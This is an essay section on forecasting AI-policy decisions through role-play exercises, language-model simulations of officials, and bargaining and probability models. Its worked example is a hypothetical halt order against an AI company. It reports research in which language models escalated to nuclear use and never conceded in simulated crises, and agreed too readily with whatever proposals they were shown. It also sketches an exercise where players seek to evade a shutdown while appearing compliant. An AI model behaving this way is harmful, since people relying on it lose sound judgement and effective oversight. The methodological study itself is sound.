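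The results are strong enough that a writer with an important decision point should try acting it out. However, the 158 role-play forecasts concern only six conflicts, and role-players who start from the same flawed description may all make the same mistake. Accuracy also varied a good deal between conflicts. Green and Armstrong favoured the method and chose the test cases themselves.

Their conflicts also had a few parties, an identifiable decision and a short list of possible results. The meeting on the halt order has these features, but the course of American AI policy between 2027 and 2030 does not. Even if role-play predicted each decision with 60 per cent accuracy, it would get five independent decisions all right only about 8 per cent of the time.

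A researcher could run the same test on past decisions about AI. Players could take the parts of the Pentagon and Anthropic in February 2026, or of OpenAI's board, staff and investors in November 2023. It would be hard to find players who understand the situation but don't recognise the real events.

### Who sits in the chairs

Most exercises use people who have never held the jobs they play. Smith and colleagues are unusually open about this. They report that the four runs of Robot Insurgency had 50 players, 17 of them current or former officials and 33 of them analysts. The fourth run had only officials, while the third had one official among 12 players. A comparison of the two groups' choices would have been valuable, but the report doesn't include one.

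Research is mixed on whether elites make decisions differently from other people. In a 2006 experiment, Alex Mintz, Steven Redd and Arnold Vedlitz gave military officers and students the same counterterrorism problem, and found that the two groups approached it differently and often made different choices. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer later reanalysed 162 comparisons from experiments run on both elites and ordinary citizens. He found that the two groups usually responded similarly to changes in conditions, and that many of the remaining differences reflected the elites' demographic characteristics, such as age, sex and education.

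These findings are compatible, because students might order a halt more often than officials would even if a newspaper leak makes both groups more willing to order one. An organiser can therefore use students with some confidence to study the effect of the leak, but should be much more cautious about using them to estimate how often a president would order a halt. Green and Armstrong's role-players, who were mostly students, did well even at predicting outcomes, although few of the conflicts required knowledge of how a government works.

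Serving officials are available if the exercise is short enough. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior government policymakers. These officials played cabinet members, so most were acting above their real rank. Willing players may also be unrepresentative. RAND looked for people who worked on AI policy or had shown an interest in it, but a real Treasury Secretary might not have thought about AI policy before the meeting.

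### Imaginary stakes

Players don't risk losing an election, a fortune or a war, as the people they portray might. In 1999, Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth reviewed 74 experiments to see whether paying people for performance changed what they did. Most often it didn't change average performance, though it did make behaviour less erratic. That is mildly reassuring, but the payments were small compared with what a company would lose in a halt.

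Low stakes don't necessarily make players reckless. Reid Pauly studied declassified records of American war games from the Cold War, some of which included senior officials, and found that players were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons even in a game. They may have wanted to look responsible in front of their colleagues. A real president would share that motive but would also have to think about voters.

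For AI scenarios, the more serious danger is that players give things up too easily. Someone playing a rival chief executive loses nothing real by handing over imaginary data centres. Exercises may therefore encourage the mistake *AI 2027* made when it had OpenBrain's five rivals give up their computing power too easily. One remedy is to say in the executive's brief that a shareholder will sue over such a concession, and to have someone play that shareholder.

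### Answers built into the game

RAND's players chose from options that the organisers had drafted. Agencies limit a real president's choices in a similar way, but the players' favourite option may reflect how the organisers drafted the list. What players ask for may likewise reflect the scenario's design. Robot Insurgency withheld the attacker's identity, and its players then called for a better way to identify attackers. They may well be right, but they would probably have made a different first request if the scenario had named the attacker and hidden the extent of the damage.

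Organisers can reduce this problem by letting an outsider write the options, publishing the briefs and recording any move the facilitator refuses. They can also ask players in the debrief what they wanted to do but couldn't. In the halt example, players limited to "stop", "test only" and "continue" couldn't propose a joint pause to China, which is the most interesting possibility.

Another remedy is to make players attack their own proposal. *Violet Teaming in Practice* (Batalis, Connors and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot workshop on AI for detecting disease outbreaks, which followed one imaginary technology through three sessions of about an hour each. Violet teaming examines a technology together with the people and institutions that use it, looking for both weaknesses and ways to fix them. Groups of four or five first advised the Defense Department on what to build. They then played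 well-resourced attackers deciding whether the same technology would help them, and finally government managers who had to deploy it safely.

The organisers tried to give every group a technical expert, a specialist in the field, a security expert and someone with policy or implementation experience. They explained all three sessions at the start, and believe this made participants more candid about misuse because participants knew they would get a chance to fix the problems. A short debrief followed each session.

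In the attackers' session, the groups found that this technology only complicated a terrorist's plan to design a worse pathogen, although many people had worried that biological AI tools would help with such plans. They saw more danger in someone corrupting the data to produce a flood of false alarms, which could hide a real attack. In several cases, later sessions led the groups to revise earlier ideas. Batalis and colleagues had no comparison group, so these are impressions from one workshop, but the format is easy to copy.

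For the halt example, players would choose the President's order in the first session. In the second, they would play the company's lawyers and engineers, looking for ways to keep the model running while appearing to comply. In the third, they would play the inspectors who have to shut the model down. An exercise that simulated only a single National Security Council meeting would never reach the inspectors' problem.

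### Repeating the game with one change

Few organisers run the same game enough times to estimate how often an outcome occurs. If the President orders a halt in all four runs of an exercise, that does not show a halt is nearly certain, because four in a row would occur about 6 per cent of the time (0.5⁴) even if the true chance were 50 per cent. The runs often differ too. RAND made small changes to Robot Insurgency between sessions to sharpen the discussion, which was sensible for its purpose but makes the runs harder to combine.

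Experimental war-gaming tests the effect of one condition by changing it across many games. Erik Lin-Greenberg, for example, had groups respond to the shooting down of an American aircraft, which had a crew in some games and was a drone in others. Players retaliated less when it was a drone. Because the rest of the situation was the same, he could attribute the difference to the crew with much more confidence than a facilitator could by comparing two unrelated games.

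Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer used a larger design, with 580 players, in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). Teams ran a fictional country in a crisis. The researchers varied whether a team had a cyber weapon that could disable the enemy's nuclear command system, and whether its own system was vulnerable. The games gave little support to many strategists' fear that a vulnerable side would rush to use its nuclear weapons before losing control of them. The greater danger came from teams that trusted their cyber weapon too much and attacked the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively.

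An organiser could do the same with the halt example by varying only the newspaper story. Suppose 20 groups know that the story will appear within days and 14 of them order a halt, while 20 other groups expect no story and 8 order a halt. The difference is 30 percentage points, with a standard error of 15 (the square root of 0.7 × 0.3/20 + 0.4 × 0.6/20), so the true effect on such players could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 60 points. With ten players in each two-hour game, even this rough estimate takes 800 player hours, more than half of what RAND had used on nine scenarios when Girven counted.

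Human players are costly, so some researchers now have language models play the roles. An organiser using human players can vary perhaps one or two conditions, and should choose the ones the scenario depends on most.

### What a writer can take from an exercise

An exercise can reliably show that an option exists, that two aims conflict or that nobody knows who is in charge. Crimson Contagion, a series of US government exercises in 2019, simulated an influenza pandemic that began in China. Officials found confusion over which federal agency would lead, along with shortages of equipment and money. Covid-19 exposed similar problems within months. The exercises were useful even though they didn't estimate when a pandemic would come.

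The same reasoning applies to a single run of the halt example. If the Attorney General asks which law supports the order and no one can answer, the writer has found a gap that a real meeting would probably face too. If the chief executive offers a two-week pause and everyone accepts, the writer has found a plausible compromise. But one run doesn't show that this compromise is certain, or even that it is the most likely result.

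Estimating the probability of an outcome would take many runs with suitable players and a record of how often similar exercises had matched real decisions. Green and Armstrong began such a record for ordinary conflicts. Until there is one for AI crises, forecasters who cite an exercise in a scenario should state who played, what the players' briefs contained, how many times they played and how the other runs ended.

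## Simulating decision-makers with language models

Language models can take the place of the human players in an exercise. A model can play the same meeting thousands of times for far less than it would cost with people. Finding out whether it chooses as real officials would is much harder.

### How a simulation works

To simulate the halt example, a researcher writes instructions for a language model to play each role. The President's instructions would include his goals, temperament and legal powers, the company's report, the intelligence on China, and a menu of actions such as stopping all work or allowing testing only. Other copies of the model, or different models, play the cabinet secretaries and the chief executive. A program passes messages between them for several rounds, and a fixed rule or another model determines the outcome of each round. The program then resets everything and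 runs the meeting again. Results vary between runs because a language model's output is partly random.

*FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2026) simulates the Federal Open Market Committee, whose twelve voting members set US interest rates. Each simulated member gets a biography, a record of past views and the economic data available at the time. The members discuss the economy, with junior ones speaking first, and then say which rate they favour. The chair proposes a rate and everyone votes. If most members dissent, the committee adopts the median of their preferred rates.

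This design lets researchers change one thing and leave the rest alone. Kazinnik and Sinclair simulated a period of high inflation and rising unemployment, and replaced four of the twelve members with past officials who had favoured either higher or lower rates. The year-end rate differed by 1.68 percentage points between the two versions.

Repetition also makes estimates more precise. With 2,000 simulated games of each kind instead of 20 human ones, the standard error for the effect of the newspaper leak would fall from 15 percentage points to 1.5. But the simulated games would measure the leak's effect on the model, which may differ from its effect on a president.

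### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action could differ from the announced intention. A program worked out the results and sometimes made a nuclear-level action more extreme, to represent an accident.

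Models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Eight of the available actions were concessions of some kind, but no model ever chose one, even when losing.

Deadlines seemed to matter a lot. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, and won six of eight when there was one. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one. GPT-5.2 was restrained in the open-ended games, but near a deadline it went as far as threatening all-out nuclear attack. There were few games, and Payne acknowledges that those with deadlines also had different storylines, so we can't be sure the deadline caused the change.

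The rules also encouraged escalation, because the program generally gave territory to whichever side acted more aggressively. The 95 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to how real leaders would behave. The differences between models are harder to attribute to the rules, since all three models played by the same ones. In a scenario about defending an ally, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signals, while Claude and Gemini reached threats of all-out nuclear attack in a 16-turn game. A forecaster who runs only one model may be measuring that model's tendencies.

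Earlier, in 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had found that several language models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. That year, Max Lamparth and colleagues also compared models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, reacted strongly to how the scenario was framed, and could not represent meaningful differences between opponents.

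*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026), a newer comparison, gave six models the same briefings and menus of options that American students had used in four crisis simulations, three about international tensions and one about a wildfire. Depending on the model, the models picked the same action as the students in 25 to 54 per cent of decisions in the first round, but in only 16 to 33 per cent in the second. With three to six options per decision, random picks would match 17 to 33 per cent of the time, so by the second round the models did little or no better than chance.

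That may be too harsh on the models, because two groups of students might not have agreed with each other either. A fair test would have several groups of people play each role.

### Checking simulations against real votes

Simulations of parliaments and central banks can be checked against published decisions, unlike simulations of invented crises. Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025), in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, simulated how 710 members would vote on 47 votes held in 2024. They gave a model each member's party, country and personal details, along with anonymised speeches from the debate, and asked how the member would vote. Hou, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FedSight AI*, simulated 16 meetings of the Federal Reserve committee. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, asked models, among other things,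 which of 99 bills on AI would pass.

The scores in the table aren't comparable between rows, so each is best compared with the simple rule in the same row. Balanced accuracy is the average of two success rates, one for bills that passed and one for bills that failed. Weighted F1 runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed votes and false alarms.

| Study | Real decisions | Simulation or model | Simple rule |
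|---|---|---|---|
| Kazinnik and Sinclair | 218 Fed meetings, 2000–2026 | 91% right on rise, cut or no change | 66% (always "no change") |
| Hou and colleagues | 16 Fed meetings, 2023–2024 | 94% right | 56% (always "no change") |
| Kreutner and colleagues | 27,770 individual votes, 2024 | Weighted F1 of 0.79 | 0.67 (always "in favour") |
| Le and colleagues | 99 AI bills | Balanced accuracy of 0.89 | 0.86 (whether the bill is US federal) |

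The Federal Reserve results look best, but those simulations used information that a scenario writer wouldn't have. Hou and colleagues included market-implied odds of each decision, so their simulation may largely have repeated what traders already expected. Kazinnik and Sinclair reset their simulation to the true interest rate before each meeting. Holm-Hadulla (2026) reviewed an earlier version of their paper in *Discussion of FOMC in Silico* and noted that accuracy was "much lower" in a test without this kind of information. A scenario writer can't reset a scenario about 2028 to the actual outcome after each decision, so its errors will accumulate.

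Kazinnik and Sinclair's simulation also underestimated unusual decisions. The Federal Reserve raised rates by 0.75 percentage points several times in 2022, but the simulated committee tended to choose 0.5. It understated the emergency cut of March 2020 as well. An order to halt a leading company's research would be at least as unusual.

Kreutner and colleagues correctly predicted most political groups' majority positions, but their best model almost never predicted an abstention and did worst on the far left and far right. Accuracy also depends on the choice of model. *Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science* (2025) reports that the best model simulated countries' votes at the United Nations with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, while three others scored between 0.43 and 0.72.

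Simulated discussion seems to add little accuracy. When Kazinnik and Sinclair skipped the debate and combined the members' initial opinions with a formula, the average error was 0.075 percentage points, slightly lower than the 0.083 with debate. Le and colleagues found that one prompt covering all the affected groups predicted who would gain or lose from a policy better than separate agents did, and that 20 rounds of messages brought no consistent improvement. Human role-players, by contrast, did much better than people who only thought about the roles. A forecaster who just wants a probability from a language model should probably ask for one directly, and save the simulated meeting for finding options and objections.

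### Building a scenario with a simulated panel

In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) constructed scenarios by having one model play five experts discussing Germany's energy transition up to 2050. The experts covered policy, technology, infrastructure, society and international affairs. They had instructions to challenge each other and record dissent, but to reach a consensus on every item.

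The panel chose 15 factors and gave each three possible states, which allows about 14 million combinations. It then scored how strongly each state of one factor helps or hinders each state of another, from −3 to +3. A program adds up the scores and treats a combination as consistent if every factor is in the state with the highest total, given the states of the others. Ross and Ross varied the scores at random, more widely where the panel was less confident, and ran the program many times to produce different paths to 2050. A second simulated panel picked a preferred path, and a third turned it into numbers for energy models.

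The same method could check a story based on the halt example. Suppose public alarm scores +2 for a halt and −1 for continuing, while a narrow lead over China scores −3 for a halt and +2 for continuing. The totals are −1 for a halt and +1 for continuing, so a story with an alarmed public, a narrow lead and a halt would be inconsistent unless the writer added another factor favouring a halt.

This makes a scenario's assumptions easy to inspect, and Ross and Ross kept over 250,000 words of transcripts. But the scores are still a model's judgements. Agreement among five experts played by one model is much weaker evidence than agreement among five people. Ross and Ross also warn that a consistent set of states may not make a coherent story. The method is better suited to exploring a set of scenarios than to forecasting.

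### Does the model already know the answer?

A model whose training data covers a past decision may reproduce it from memory. When Kazinnik and Sinclair asked their model for each Federal Reserve decision without giving it any economic data, it got 97 per cent right.

The best way to test whether a model is recalling outcomes is to use decisions made after its training data ends. The simulation's average error was 0.091 percentage points on the 22 meetings after that date, against 0.082 on the earlier ones. Some of its biggest errors were on famous meetings that the model could recall correctly. Both findings suggest it wasn't simply recalling outcomes. However, it got the direction right at only 78 per cent of meetings since September 2023, compared with 91 per cent overall. The difference could be chance, given so few meetings.

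Other studies are less protected against the risk that the model may have seen the outcomes in training. Six of the 16 meetings that Hou and colleagues simulated took place before their model's training data ended. They argue that reasoning from current data reduces the problem, but only meetings held after the training data ended can show that. Le and colleagues' multi-agent system scored 0.96 on AI bills, but 64 per cent of those bills had already been decided when the models were trained.

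The briefing can also give a model hindsight. Le and colleagues checked a sample of the background events they had collected and found that 229 of those they kept came from analyses published after the bill's date. A researcher testing a model on the June 2026 export order would need a model trained before June and documents written before 12 June.

### Officials who think too much alike

Real meetings include people who know different things, misunderstand the question or hold unusual views, but simulated people tend to be more uniform. Kreutner and colleagues simulated each politician three times and got the same vote all three times in 87 per cent of cases. This consistency is fine if the vote is right, but it means that repeating the simulation gives little information about what else the politician might have done.

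Copies of one model can also share a mistake, so all 2,000 runs may repeat it. Using several models helps only partly. The six models in the crisis simulations often made different choices, but as a group their choices were slightly closer to each other's than to the students'.

To test for this, a researcher can compare the spread of simulated votes with the spread of real ones, including dissents and abstentions. Giving each simulated decision-maker a different briefing may also help. Holm-Hadulla pointed out that all the simulated central bankers received the same information and differed only in their personas. In the halt example, the Defense Secretary and the Commerce Secretary would have heard about the sabotage from different people, so the instructions for simulating them should differ too.

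### Sensitivity to wording

*FlockVote* (2025), a simulation of voters in American presidential elections, found that small changes in phrasing had large effects and reordering the material made some simulated swing voters switch sides.

Le and colleagues found something similar when they simulated the 2022 controls on chip exports to China. With the standard instructions, none of 77 proposed coalitions connected American and Chinese actors. When the instructions asked for a partner from the other side, 37 of 72 did. A forecaster who saw only the second set of results might conclude that cooperation with China was quite likely.

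They also tested what makes a simulated actor take up another's proposal. Actors took the proposed action 6 per cent of the time without the proposal, 36 per cent after a full persuasive pitch, and 41 per cent when it was simply listed as an option. Adding a joint pause with China to the simulated President's list of options may therefore make him choose it more often, regardless of the arguments for it.

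The remedy is to write several versions of the instructions before seeing any results, and to report the full range of results. Kazinnik and Sinclair did some of this. In one experiment, the President publicly demanded that the committee cut rates by one percentage point, and the committee moved by about 0.1 points. The effect persisted when they reworded the demand in two other ways, at 0.11 and 0.13 points, but it might still come from the model's tendency to drift towards any number in its instructions.

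### Too agreeable, or too aggressive

Developers train chatbots to be helpful, which may make them poor at refusing. When Kreutner and colleagues gave a model no politician to imitate, it voted for 43 of the 47 proposals. When they replaced the debate with speeches arguing the opposite, it still voted for 32. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) reports that models tend to take progressive positions when researchers remove the persona.

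A model can be agreeable about legislation and still refuse every concession in a nuclear crisis, as Payne's did. Researchers therefore can't apply one general correction for bias and have to measure the bias in the kind of decision they want to forecast.

To check for agreeableness in the halt example, the researcher could ask the simulated President to approve an order stopping the work in half the runs, and a plan to continue it in the other half. If he approves the order in 70 per cent of the first half and the plan in 70 per cent of the second, he is mostly agreeing with whatever he is asked to approve. To check for aggression, the researcher could simulate past crises that ended in compromise and count how often the models compromise too.

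### Nothing to lose

A language model playing an Attorney General can't be fired, lose an election or go to prison for ignoring a court. Human players don't face these risks either, but they have the advantage of knowing people who do.

Researchers can write such pressures into a simulation's rules. *PoliticalSim* (Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2026) simulates a legislature in which members elected by a district receive a payoff that depends 70 per cent on their constituency's interests and 30 per cent on their party's position, with a penalty for expanding a bill too far. Researchers can switch off individual pressures to see what changes. But the weights are assumptions, and they can't be checked against real votes because the bills are fictional.

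A simulation's apparent findings can also come from its written rules. In another of Kazinnik and Sinclair's experiments, the President privately got the chair to propose a much lower rate. The other members rejected it, and the final rate hardly changed. That outcome follows closely from the rule that the committee's median replaces a failed proposal. Real members might worry about their careers, and a real chair would have other ways to persuade them.

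Simulated officials may also skip legal procedure. *Point of Order* (2025) checks whether a simulated civic meeting attempts a vote when its agenda calls for one. In the halt example, a researcher could check whether anyone asks which statute supports the order. The researcher can also test whether career pressure affects the model's choices by removing it from the instructions and seeing if they change. It is harder to establish whether they change by a realistic amount, because that requires past cases where officials faced different pressures.

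### Can known biases be corrected?

Defenders think these problems are manageable. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, a 2025 paper by Jacy Anthis and colleagues, argues that the main challenges are tractable and that simulations are already useful for exploratory work. Payne believes that models could become a powerful tool for studying crises if researchers establish where the models' reasoning does and doesn't match people's.

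Le and colleagues gave a small model extra training on past AI policies, and it scored 0.85 at predicting whether a policy would help or harm the groups it affected. Much larger models without that training scored at least 0.17 lower. Showing models 16 past cases with the correct answers also improved their predictions in eight of nine set-ups. Giving one model detailed profiles of the actors made its predictions worse, which is some evidence against the idea that richer character descriptions make a simulation more realistic.

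Correcting one bias can create another. When Kreutner and colleagues reversed the speeches to remove their model's tendency to vote in favour, the model became slightly too inclined to vote against, and its overall score fell from 0.77 to 0.75.

A bigger limitation is that correction needs many past cases with known answers. Le and colleagues had about 2,200 training examples for one of their tests, whereas the Federal Reserve committee meets about eight times a year and governments have made only a handful of decisions about stopping a dangerous AI model. The evidence therefore supports the defenders for frequent, well-recorded decisions, but their view is largely untested for decisions to halt a model.

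A forecaster could still start with the decisions of 2026, such as the export order against Anthropic and OpenAI's two training pauses. Five cases would not be enough, because someone guessing yes or no at random has a 19 per cent chance of getting at least four right. The simulation might do better at showing whether a factor makes a decision more or less likely. Suppose one model orders a halt in 60 per cent of runs and another in 20 per cent, but the newspaper leak makes a halt more likely in both, under every wording. The forecaster shouldn't use either percentage, but would have some reason to think that a leak makes a halt more likely.

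## Bargaining models and probability forecasts

Political scientists were forecasting negotiations from a few numbers per participant long before language models could simulate the participants. Their simplest method takes a few minutes with a calculator and has done surprisingly well in tests against more elaborate ones.

### A weighted average

The forecaster gives each player three numbers. Position is the outcome the player is asking for, on a scale from 0 to 100. Power is how much the player could sway the others by trying as hard as possible, and salience is how much the player cares about this issue compared with everything else. The forecast is the average of the positions, weighted by power times salience:

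predicted outcome = sum of (position × power × salience) ÷ sum of (power × salience)

In the halt example, 0 means no government action and 100 means a full halt. Letting work continue under federal inspectors might score about 25, and allowing only testing might score about 80. The figures in the table are illustrative.

| Player | Position | Power | Salience | Weight | Position × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
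| White House | 20 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 12.0 |
| Defense Department | 10 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 5.6 |
| Commerce Department | 70 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 18.9 |
| The company | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.0 |
| Congressional leaders | 60 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 10.8 |
| Total | | | | 2.11 | 47.3 |

The result is 47.3 ÷ 2.11, or about 22. This is a position on the scale, close to the company's plan with inspectors added, not a 22 per cent chance of a halt.

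If the newspaper story made the congressional leaders care twice as much, raising their salience to 0.6, the forecast would rise only to about 25, because they started with less than a tenth of the total weight. If the White House's position moved from 20 to 60 instead, the forecast would be 34. A writer who wants alarm in Congress to produce a halt therefore has to show it changing the President's mind.

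The formula leaves out procedure. The President can sign the order alone, yet he has only 28 per cent of the weight. If he didn't need anyone else, the forecast would be his own position. An average makes more sense when he needs the Defense Department to carry out the order, the company to obey it and Congress to pay for the inspectors.

### What Bueno de Mesquita's model adds

The average leaves every player's position where it started. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist at New York University, built a model in which players put pressure on each other and change their positions. He never published the code, which belongs to his former firm, so *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model*, by Scholz, Calbert and Smith, reconstructs the older version of the model from his books and articles.

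In each round, every player considers whether to challenge each of the others, which means pressing them to adopt its position. A target that cares little about the issue will probably give in. If it resists, the result depends on the other players, who back whichever side's position is closer to theirs. A player's support counts for more if it is powerful, cares a lot about the issue, and is much closer to one side than the other.

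With the numbers in the table, the White House would have a 79 per cent chance of winning a fight with the congressional leaders. It probably wouldn't have to fight, since leaders with a salience of 0.3 resist only 30 per cent of the time. Its overall chance of success is 94 per cent (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.79), so it makes the challenge. The Commerce Department would have only a 37 per cent chance of moving the Defense Department, which cares much more and has stronger allies. If Commerce has as much to lose as to gain, it doesn't make a challenge.

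Players who lose or compromise change their positions, and the next round begins. If the congressional leaders moved all the way to 20, the weighted average would fall from 22 to 19. A scenario writer might not have thought of this, because Congress seemed to be pushing for a halt in the newspaper story.

*A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2011) sets out the newer version, which adds a fourth number for each player. This number, resolve, measures how strongly the player prefers holding its position to reaching an agreement. Players also don't know whether an opponent prefers coercion to compromise, or whether it will fight back under pressure. They start by giving each possibility a 50 per cent chance and revise their beliefs after each exchange. The five players in the halt example would play 20 one-on-one games per round. The rounds end when the players' combined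 payoff is about to fall, a rule Bueno de Mesquita admits is arbitrary.

### The 90 per cent claim

The most famous claim for the older model is that it was right about 90 per cent of the time in more than 1,700 cases. The figure comes from Stanley Feder, a former CIA analyst. Science News' *Mathematical Fortune-Telling* reports that he used the model well over a thousand times, and that it was always right when its forecasts differed from the experts'. Its best-known success is a 1984 article forecasting that Ali Khamenei and Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani would dominate Iran after Ayatollah Khomeini, with Khamenei slightly ahead. In 1989 Khomeini died, Khamenei became Supreme Leader and Rafsanjani became president.

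Kesten Green, who ran the role-play experiments on real conflicts, noticed that in the CIA's evaluation the analysts who supplied the model's inputs were also right about 90 per cent of the time. Bueno de Mesquita replies that Green left out a stricter measure in the same evaluation. The model predicted the exact outcome about 60 per cent of the time, and the analysts half as often. But he concedes that the meaning of the 90 per cent is "not as clear as I would like", because most of the assessments don't explain how they measured accuracy.

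The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who tracked the forecasts of 284 experts over two decades and found most of them poor, raised a broader objection. He argued that a high hit rate means little unless we know how many false alarms there were and how hard the questions were, since anyone can forecast that it won't rain in Phoenix. Beating individual experts is also easy, because a plain average of their opinions often does it.

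Bueno de Mesquita (2010) answers him in *Judging Judgment* by listing questions whose answers were far from obvious, such as whether the coup in the Soviet Union would succeed, and pointing to hundreds of forecasts in academic publications. In a new test, he also had the newer model use only data from 1980 to predict how democratic roughly 100 countries would be in each year up to 2008, and compared its predictions with a rule that nothing would change. The rule did better in the 1980s, and the model did better after 1990.

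This kind of comparison is fair, but he made this one long after the events. One of the model's inputs came from a theory he published in 2009, so hindsight about the end of the Cold War could have influenced that input.

The reconstruction by Scholz and colleagues raises a different doubt, because the forecast depended on when they stopped. They worked through one of his published examples, a European dispute over how long to delay emission standards for medium-sized cars, and roughly reproduced his results for how the countries would confront each other. But the predicted delay didn't settle. It was 8.4 years after the first round, 9.9 after the next four, then 7.4, 8.8 and 9.6.

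Results also changed considerably with the assumed probability that an unchallenged player would keep its position, which had no firm basis. The researchers could not reproduce another example at all, and thought it premature to build on the model.

In this case, Bueno de Mesquita's model came closer than the simple weighted average of the same inputs. The countries agreed on 8.83 years. His calculation gave 8.35 years, or 9.05 if talks dragged on, while the weighted average gives 7.4.

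### Tests on European Union decisions

The best comparison of bargaining models uses European Union decisions. For *The European Union Decides* (2006), Robert Thomson and colleagues interviewed experts about 162 disputed issues in EU legislation and recorded what each government wanted, how much it cared and what the EU decided. Contributors then ran rival models on the same data. Achen's *Evaluating political decision-making models*, the book's evaluation of them, reports that the weighted average did at least as well as any of the complex models.

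Bueno de Mesquita later ran both of his models on these issues and on nine others. The table gives the average distance between the forecast and the outcome on the 100-point scale when every government is given equal power.

| Issues | Weighted average | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 162 | 22.5 | 30.2 | 22.8 |
| 111 new measures, not amendments | 23.8 | 31.1 | 23.4 |
| 37 with no existing policy to fall back on | 19.4 | 29.4 | 16.9 |
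| 9 separate issues with data on resolve | 11.8 | 21.5 | 8.9 |

The older model, which is behind the 90 per cent claim, did worst in every row. Bueno de Mesquita argues that it suits conflicts where players can threaten each other, whereas EU governments bargain with the same partners year after year and trade favours. The newer model did better than the average on the more competitive issues, which supports his argument, though its clearest advantage comes from nine cases.

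*Bargaining Power in the European Union*, by Schneider, Finke and Bailer, tested versions of the Nash bargaining solution, a formula that picks the outcome with the highest product of everyone's gains over no deal. The most accurate version gave more weight to governments that cared more about the issue, and its average error on the 162 issues was 19.5 points. Versions that gave more weight to powerful governments were less accurate on average. Opposition at home was not an important bargaining resource, which, at least inside the EU, counts against Putnam's idea that domestic constraints help a negotiator.

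All these errors are large. In the halt example, a 22-point error could mean that the government does nothing or that it imposes restrictions well beyond inspection. Half of the weighted average's forecasts were within about 14 points, but a minority were very far off.

Researchers had also mostly checked these models against final decisions. Arregui, Stokman and Thomson (2004) point out in *Bargaining in the European Union* that nobody had tested whether governments changed position in the way the models assume. A model can therefore predict the right decision but be wrong about how governments reached it, which is a serious problem for scenario writers, who have to describe that process.

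For a decision like the halt, it makes sense to start with the weighted average, vary the inputs, and use the elaborate model only for ideas about who might pressure whom. If the White House's position could be anywhere from 0 to 60, the average ranges from 17 to 34. Nothing in that range is close to a full halt, which is more useful to know than the single figure of 22.

### From one step to a chain

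A bargaining model predicts the terms of a decision. A scenario also needs the probability of a series of events, which forecasters usually calculate with a decision tree. Each branch of the tree has a probability that assumes everything earlier on the path has happened.

Suppose the halt needs five steps: the safety team's warning reaches the President, he decides to stop the work, his lawyers find a usable statute, no judge suspends the order, and the engineers switch off every copy. If each step has an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent.

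Breaking the forecast into conditional steps makes it easier to update and shows where forecasters disagree. Once the warning has reached the President, for example, the chance of a halt rises to 41 per cent. Two forecasters who put the chance of a halt at 10 and 40 per cent may agree about the President and differ only about the courts, in which case they should ask a lawyer about that step.

Conditional forecasts are easy to misread as advice. Presidents are more likely to order a halt when the evidence of danger is strong, so forecasters might give a higher chance of disaster with a halt than without one. That wouldn't mean a halt raises the risk. A question meant to compare the two policies has to hold the evidence constant, for example by asking for the chance of disaster with and without a halt after an independent laboratory has confirmed the sabotage.

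### Why detailed stories seem likelier

Adding an event to a story can't make it more probable, but it often makes it more convincing. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment with professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations the next year. Another group estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a suspension. The second group's typical estimate was about three times as high, although both events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone. The invasion provided a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine.

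Scenarios give reasons throughout, so both their readers and their writers can make the same error. When Tetlock asked experts to imagine different futures in detail, they raised their estimates for each one until the total was well over 100 per cent. Open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, were especially prone to this. A simple check is to list all the alternatives, including "something else", and make their probabilities add up to 100 per cent.

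Defenders of scenarios reasonably reply that a scenario stands for a family of similar paths, so nobody should take it as a bet on every detail. If the five-step chain fails somewhere, the work might still stop because the company pauses on its own or staff refuse to continue. If the chance of that is 20 per cent when the chain fails, the overall chance that the work stops is 46 per cent (0.33 + 0.67 × 0.2), compared with 33 per cent for the one route the story describes.

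But the writer has to say in advance what belongs to the family. A stranger could check the claim "Before 2030, a federal order stops a leading company's work on its strongest model for at least 30 days", whereas "The government gets tough on AI" would fit almost anything. The 5 to 20 per cent chance for *AI 2040*'s plan "or something like it" would be hard to score, since two readers could disagree about whether a weaker deal counts.

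### Scoring a political forecast

The Brier score is the standard measure of a probability forecast's accuracy. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent gets 0.25.

If forecasters are asked whether Congress will pass a law on halting dangerous models by a certain date, and it doesn't, one who said 70 per cent scores 0.7², or 0.49, and one who said 20 per cent scores 0.2², or 0.04. Some tournaments add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles both scores.

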